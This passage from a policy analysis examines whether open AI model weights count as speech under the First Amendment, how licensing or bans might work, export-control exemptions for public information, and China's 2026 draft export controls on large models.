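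*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion for language models. Paradis argues that the algorithms that run a model are instructions, which governments may regulate fairly freely, while the weights are data that represent a huge collection of human speech. Developers choose what goes into that collection, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the curation of other people's speech as expressive. He concludes that courts should apply strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

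Paradis has a good answer to the objection that nobody can read weights, which is that nobody can read the pits in a compact disc either. But a disc player reproduces a song that somebody recorded, while a model produces sentences that nobody wrote and that its developer usually cannot predict. The comparison therefore supports protecting the training data more than the finished weights. His argument about curation is stronger, although it applies better to a developer that deliberately shaped its model's outlook than to one that trained on whatever text it could get.

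His theory also has an awkward consequence for security policy. He limits it to language models and assumes that a protein-folding model deserves only the protection that scientific data gets. A specialised biology model, which may be among the most dangerous models to publish, would then be easier to restrict than a general chatbot with some of the same knowledge.

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies on the public's right to receive information as well as on editorial control. This argument concerns what models write, so it helps users more than it helps someone who wants to distribute the file. Under existing cases, Rozenshtein's view of the weights seems more likely to prevail, at least for a commercial release. This prediction is shaky because no appeals court has considered weights and the Supreme Court may soon change the test.

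### Permission before publishing

A licence requirement raises no special constitutional problem if weights are only a product, just as drug approval raises none. If weights are speech, it matters that a licence restricts them before publication. American courts presume that such prior restraints are unconstitutional, even where the government could punish the same publication afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

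The government's best argument for a prior restraint is that punishment after publication is a poor remedy, because a fine does not bring back copies of the weights. The government would have to prove that a particular release threatened grave and imminent harm. It could not do so by showing that training the model took more than 10^26 operations, but it might with test results showing that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

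Foreign publication would weaken the government's case in court as well as in practice. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could at first stop newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir, but not after the book had come out in the United States.

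An American developer could argue in court that a Chinese company had already published an equally capable model, so the restriction no longer prevented any harm. Even intermediate scrutiny requires the government to show that its rule will actually reduce the harm. A limit on publication would therefore be easiest to defend while the US developer was clearly ahead, and harder to defend as Chinese companies came closer to publishing an equally capable model.

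Foreign competition matters less legally if model weights are not speech. Cremean notes that before officials control an emerging technology, the Export Control Reform Act requires them to consider its development abroad, the control's effect on American developers, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. But courts usually defer to the government's export decisions, so a developer could rarely win by arguing that officials had judged these factors badly.

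### A licensing system with protections for speech

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether courts will treat model weights as speech. He argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections in case they do.

The Supreme Court described the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The censor must decide within a short, fixed period. A court must be able to review a refusal promptly, and the government must justify the refusal to that court. Later cases also required clear criteria, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant.

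Such a system for weights might give officials 30 days to test a finished model. They could refuse release only if they found a capability named in the law, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon, that no public model already offered. If they refused, they would have to defend the decision before a judge within weeks, with secret evidence under seal if necessary. The June order to Anthropic included none of these protections.

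Vagle's approach is sensible. If courts decide that weights are a product, the procedural protections will have slowed the government only a little. Without them, courts would probably strike down the whole system as soon as they decided that weights are speech, perhaps just when officials needed it. Even with these protections, some refusals would not stand, because under Paradis's theory each one would also have to survive strict scrutiny.

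President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set the current policy, which rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing models. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) objects that this promise means nothing if officials can impose severe restrictions after release. The problem is worse for open weights, because restrictions imposed after release come too late to be of much use.

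### What a ban would involve

Some officials have discussed banning open models outright, particularly Chinese ones. *Where the Weight Lies* (John Speed Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

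A ban would first have to define which models it covers. A rule that named particular files would miss versions that users had fine-tuned or compressed, while a rule based on capability would require testing thousands of variants. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to punish the developer who posts a model, the site that hosts it or the person who downloads it.

MacCarthy thinks a ban would be workable because American law can reach the sites and cloud companies that host models. He compares a ban with the laws against child sexual abuse material and copyright infringement, which reduce the spread of files without eliminating it. The comparison holds better for casual users than for determined attackers.

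New Jersey's law is a small example of one jurisdiction restricting files that others allow. In response to the law, Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and refuses files to unlicensed people in the state. The company also refuses anyone outside the United States, but the files remain available to most Americans, and a recipient outside New Jersey can pass them on.

Washington has also considered measures short of a ban. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists an emergency declaration restricting commercial transactions that involve Chinese models, a ban on using them in government systems, disclosure requirements, and warning letters from financial regulators. Banning them from government systems raises few speech problems, because the government is choosing its own software, but a ban on downloading them would raise many more. In 1965 the Supreme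 Court struck down a law that required Americans to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. If weights are speech, Americans may have a right to receive Chinese ones, even though Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, could not claim much First Amendment protection itself.

### Public information in other countries' export law

Other countries' export rules also exempt public information. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, exempts technology and software "in the public domain", a term it defines much as the EAR define "published". The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use items, meaning civilian goods that also have military uses, gives nearly the same definition in the notes to its control list. An open-weight model released under an MIT licence easily meets that definition.

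Wassenaar extends this exemption to encryption software, so a project like OpenBSD could export from Canada software that the United States still controlled. American law has sometimes been stricter about publication than the international standard, despite the First Amendment.

The European text is less clear than the American one about first publication. The EAR exclude information that the transaction itself makes public, while the EU exempts what someone "has made" available. This difference mattered in 2012, when the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing research in an American journal on how bird flu could spread between mammals. He applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. European governments may therefore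 have more room than the US government to license a first release, if they put weights on a control list.

An EU member can also add national controls on unlisted items for reasons of public security. But most transfers inside the EU need no licence, and other members do not automatically apply one country's additions. A French rule might therefore have little effect, because a developer could publish from Germany instead.

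### What joint action would require

Adding weights to the Wassenaar list would restrict only closed models, because the public-domain exemption would still cover any weights that a developer published. To restrict open models, the members would also have to amend the exemption. They decide by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, could block the change. China, the main foreign publisher of open weights, is not a member. The regimes for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological technology contain similar exemptions, which universities rely on when they publish research. Governments would hesitate to reopen a principle that benefits so many people just to control model weights.

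A smaller group of countries could act without amending the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2024 several members, including the United States, Britain and France, introduced similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip equipment after the full membership had failed to agree. The same countries could adopt matching licence requirements for the first publication of a few dangerous kinds of model. American law generally exempts published material from export controls, but it already makes exceptions for some encryption software and for gun files that a machine can use directly.

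Member governments would first have to agree on which models to cover. Özcan and colleagues compared the EU, the United States, China and Britain and found no common standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. Each government would also have to defend the rule in its own courts. If American judges struck down the US version, the other members would be restricting their own developers while the United States, which has the most capable developers, could not restrict its own.

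## Whether China will go on publishing

The argument that a US limit only moves release abroad depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish weights, which their government may not always allow. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring an export licence for the weights of the country's largest and best models. Developers could still publish them, because the ministries intend to license open releases automatically. But the government could later use the licensing procedure to refuse releases.

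### From private talks to a public draft

Chinese officials had been discussing limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai since June. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, a newsletter article from that summer, reports that the commerce ministry led the talks, which covered open and closed models. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary of Reuters' reporting, officials also considered restricting funding for AI start-ups and making it a national security offence to steal or leak a company's model technology.

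Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, reports in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that drafting began in the first half of the year. If that is right, officials started before Washington accused Moonshot of distillation in July, though not necessarily before it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users on 12 June. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told the account that officials kept adjusting some technical limits as the industry developed, and that the published draft reflects many of the companies' suggestions.

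The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the draft as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, but a company can apply for a licence to export a restricted one.

### Three tests for a large model

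Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, lists three tests for the core technology of large models. Meeting any one of them is enough to make a model restricted:

1. Training took at least 10^26 operations.
2. The model has at least two trillion parameters.
3. Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The compute threshold is the same as in the US diffusion rule and will go out of date in the same way. The ranking test does not have this problem, because it always covers the current top ten models. But a developer cannot be sure of a model's rank until others have tested it, and different rankings may disagree.

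Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably does not meet the compute test. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Kimi K2.5, released six months earlier, and K3 would have needed about 17 times as much to meet it. K3 easily meets the size test, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It also met the ranking test when it came out, at least by the measures in AKE Group's risk briefing *China* (2026). Independent evaluators placed it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 would therefore be restricted under both the size and ranking tests if Moonshot had not already published it.

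Size is the weakest of the three tests. Lv (2026), in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*, reports that Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B in August. By the usual naming convention, the model has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text, that it processes. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so Alibaba would have needed about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations:

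10^26 ÷ (6 × 95 × 10^9) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14

A model of this design can therefore be restricted for its size even if it was trained with far less compute than the first test requires. At 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek V4 Pro is too small to meet the size test, but Rong counts it among the world's top ten.

The draft has separate rules on training data, which apply to models of any size. It would prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service, and would restrict the export of those trained on "important data", a less sensitive legal category.

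### Serving, installing and publishing a model

In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript from the state broadcaster 央视新闻, the commerce ministry's spokesperson explained how the draft treats each way of taking a model abroad. The main question is whether restricted technology leaves China.

| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
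| Lets foreigners use it through an interface, app or website | Not a technology export |
| Installs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, eligible for automatic licensing |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export, eligible for automatic licensing |
| Keeps weights online that are already public | Outside the controls |

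A bank in Frankfurt could therefore keep using Kimi K3, as a service or by running its own downloaded copy. If the bank wanted Moonshot to install an unpublished model on its servers, Moonshot would need a licence.

The diffusion rule also did not control hosted access or published weights, but it let a US developer publish without asking anyone. The Chinese draft excludes only what is already public, so it would still control a first release. The spokesperson said, however, that exporters of open-source technology should generally be able to go ahead as soon as they file. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction between past and future releases.

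Automatic licensing would put little burden on developers while it lasted. Officials would also learn which models were about to be released, and they could start reviewing applications properly without a new law.

### The registration duty and the first releases under it

The licence requirement is only a proposal, but a duty to register took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the ministries put the revised catalogue into force. Before exporting any listed technology, a company must tell the commerce ministry the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the value of the export. The duty also covers exports that were already under way.

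A company has to register when it transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under foreign control. The last condition would cover a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus, which Rong thinks helped bring about the new controls. The ministry can also demand registration in other cases. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax soon registered, released their models openly and licensed them for use abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) dates this news to 22 October, six days after the announcement, and notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. The two cases are good evidence that registration can be quick. But Yuyuan Tantian, an account close to the government, chose them to reassure the public, and they don't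 show whether other companies decided not to file, or filed and had to wait.

Moonshot's releases allow a rough comparison of how quickly it published weights before and after the registration duty began. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and published the weights 11 days later, on 27 July, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October, a week after the duty began, and published the weights 12 days later. K3.1 Pro is as large as K3 and ranked second on a leading index at launch, so it is the kind of model the draft would restrict. If the duty delayed its publication at all, the delay was probably short.

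The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so the registration duty still applies and the three tests do not yet have legal force.

### Beijing's reasons to restrict and to publish

The commerce ministry gives misuse as a reason for the controls. Its spokesperson warned that AI systems that write and alter malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry or government networks, and that "non-state actors" might obtain them. AsiaOne reports that the abilities of American models such as Mythos had worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions.

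Chinese open models raise the same worry. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks in Lee's test. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that the model was available for download while China's draft export controls were out for comment. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for using AI to generate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws.

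These two entries may threaten open releases more than the three tests do, because no licence is available for a prohibited technology, while a model that is merely large can get an automatic one. If officials read "malicious code generation" narrowly, it covers specialised hacking tools and has little effect on open models. If they read it broadly, it could cover any general model that writes working attacks on its own. Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, which would be a sensible precaution against the broad reading, though the company may have had other reasons.

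China's reasons to keep publishing are mostly economic and diplomatic. The main one is its shortage of chips, which Cheung and Wang emphasise. Xinhua also presents open weights as a way to close an "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries, so stopping would embarrass Beijing.

American chip policy probably affects whether Chinese companies publish their models. If they had plenty of chips, they could earn more by keeping their best models closed and selling access. The US rule of November 2026 on rented computing power may therefore slow the development of the next Chinese models while giving their developers more reason to publish them.

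### Routine oversight, a lever or a step towards restraint

The ministry calls the revision routine. It has updated the catalogue repeatedly since 2001, says this update is not aimed at any country, and promises to remove technologies once they are no longer advanced. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics likewise observes in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) that export control usually does not mean an export ban. This reading fits the evidence best so far, since the draft explicitly allows for open releases and the strongest Chinese model to appear since October is free to download.

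If the reading is correct, a US limit on publication delays the release of comparable weights by no more than the usual lag between US and Chinese models, because Chinese developers will match the withheld model within months and publish their own after filing a form.

Other observers think Beijing could use the rules as leverage later. The ministries can change the automatic licensing policy that the spokesperson promised, and they can adjust the catalogue at any time. Only a few months earlier, officials had considered keeping the best future models at home. The draft would also give members of the World AI Cooperation Organization easier access to Chinese technology for capacity-building and other joint work. This preference weakens the contrast Yuyuan Tantian draws between China's approach and an American one that discriminates by country.

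A Chinese threat to stop publishing would be most effective if foreign users had no alternatives. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) cites Hugging Face figures for 2026 of about 2.05 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Qwen had about three times as many downloads as the two American companies combined. A US limit that stopped Google and Meta from publishing would remove two of the main alternatives and make the Chinese threat more effective.

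The possibility that Beijing will stop Chinese developers from publishing also makes the benefits of a US limit hard to predict. Suppose the limit gives defenders three extra months if Chinese developers keep publishing and 15 if Beijing stops them, and the chance that it stops them is one in five. The expected gain is 5.4 months (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 15), but defenders who need five months to finish a project would have a four-in-five chance of getting only three.

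Gradient Flow suggests watching how the major Chinese developers release their next models, since their practices would probably change before any formal ban. One sign would be longer gaps between a hosted launch and the release of weights. Another would be a company that used to publish its flagship model starting to publish only smaller ones. Either could also have a purely commercial explanation.

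The most hopeful interpretation is that both governments are moving towards restraint. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne. They have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. When China's commerce ministry announced the draft, it called for talks with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it.

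None of this is an agreement about weights. A channel for incidents is useful because it lets one government warn the other after something has gone wrong, but it does not keep a model from the public. The ministry also paired its language about dialogue with a promise to encourage open source. Wendy Cutler, a trade expert quoted by China Money Network, sees the draft as a sign that the trade truce between the two countries is fragile, and warns that Washington may retaliate with its own restrictions. The truce had recently led to a deal to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods.

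Still, the draft would let Chinese officials refuse a licence for one dangerous model and allow the release of others, a power that an agreement would need. The US government has no comparable power over American open weights, because President Trump's order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing and the federal review exempts open models. If China offered to hold back models that help make biological weapons, the US government could at present only ask American developers to do the same.

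Such an agreement would be easier to verify than most arms control agreements, because each side could see whether the other had published a model, but a single violation could not be undone. As in the example with ten developers, a US restriction would be most valuable if foreign developers were restricted too, so Washington could make its restriction apply only while China kept to a matching one.

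### Who could take China's place

If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing open weights now, American companies would become the leading publishers. By Raschka's December figures, the best American open model is about six months behind the closed frontier, 12 weeks further behind than the best Chinese one. A US limit would then matter far more than today, because it would bind the leading publishers.

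If both countries stopped publishing weights, France would be the most likely to take their place, because Mistral already publishes weights, and South Korea would probably come next. India, Japan, Germany and Switzerland are also possible. None of these countries has a developer at the frontier, so the public would probably wait much longer than six months for an open model as good as the best closed one.

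If China stopped publishing, developers elsewhere could still build on the weights it has already released. Beijing cannot recall the weights of K3.1 Pro, and the draft controls do not cover technology that is already public. A developer in Paris or Seoul could continue training from those weights at a fraction of the original cost, much as the United Arab Emirates did with Qwen. A halt would therefore slow progress most among the most capable open models, while capabilities close to those of K3.1 Pro would keep spreading through existing copies.
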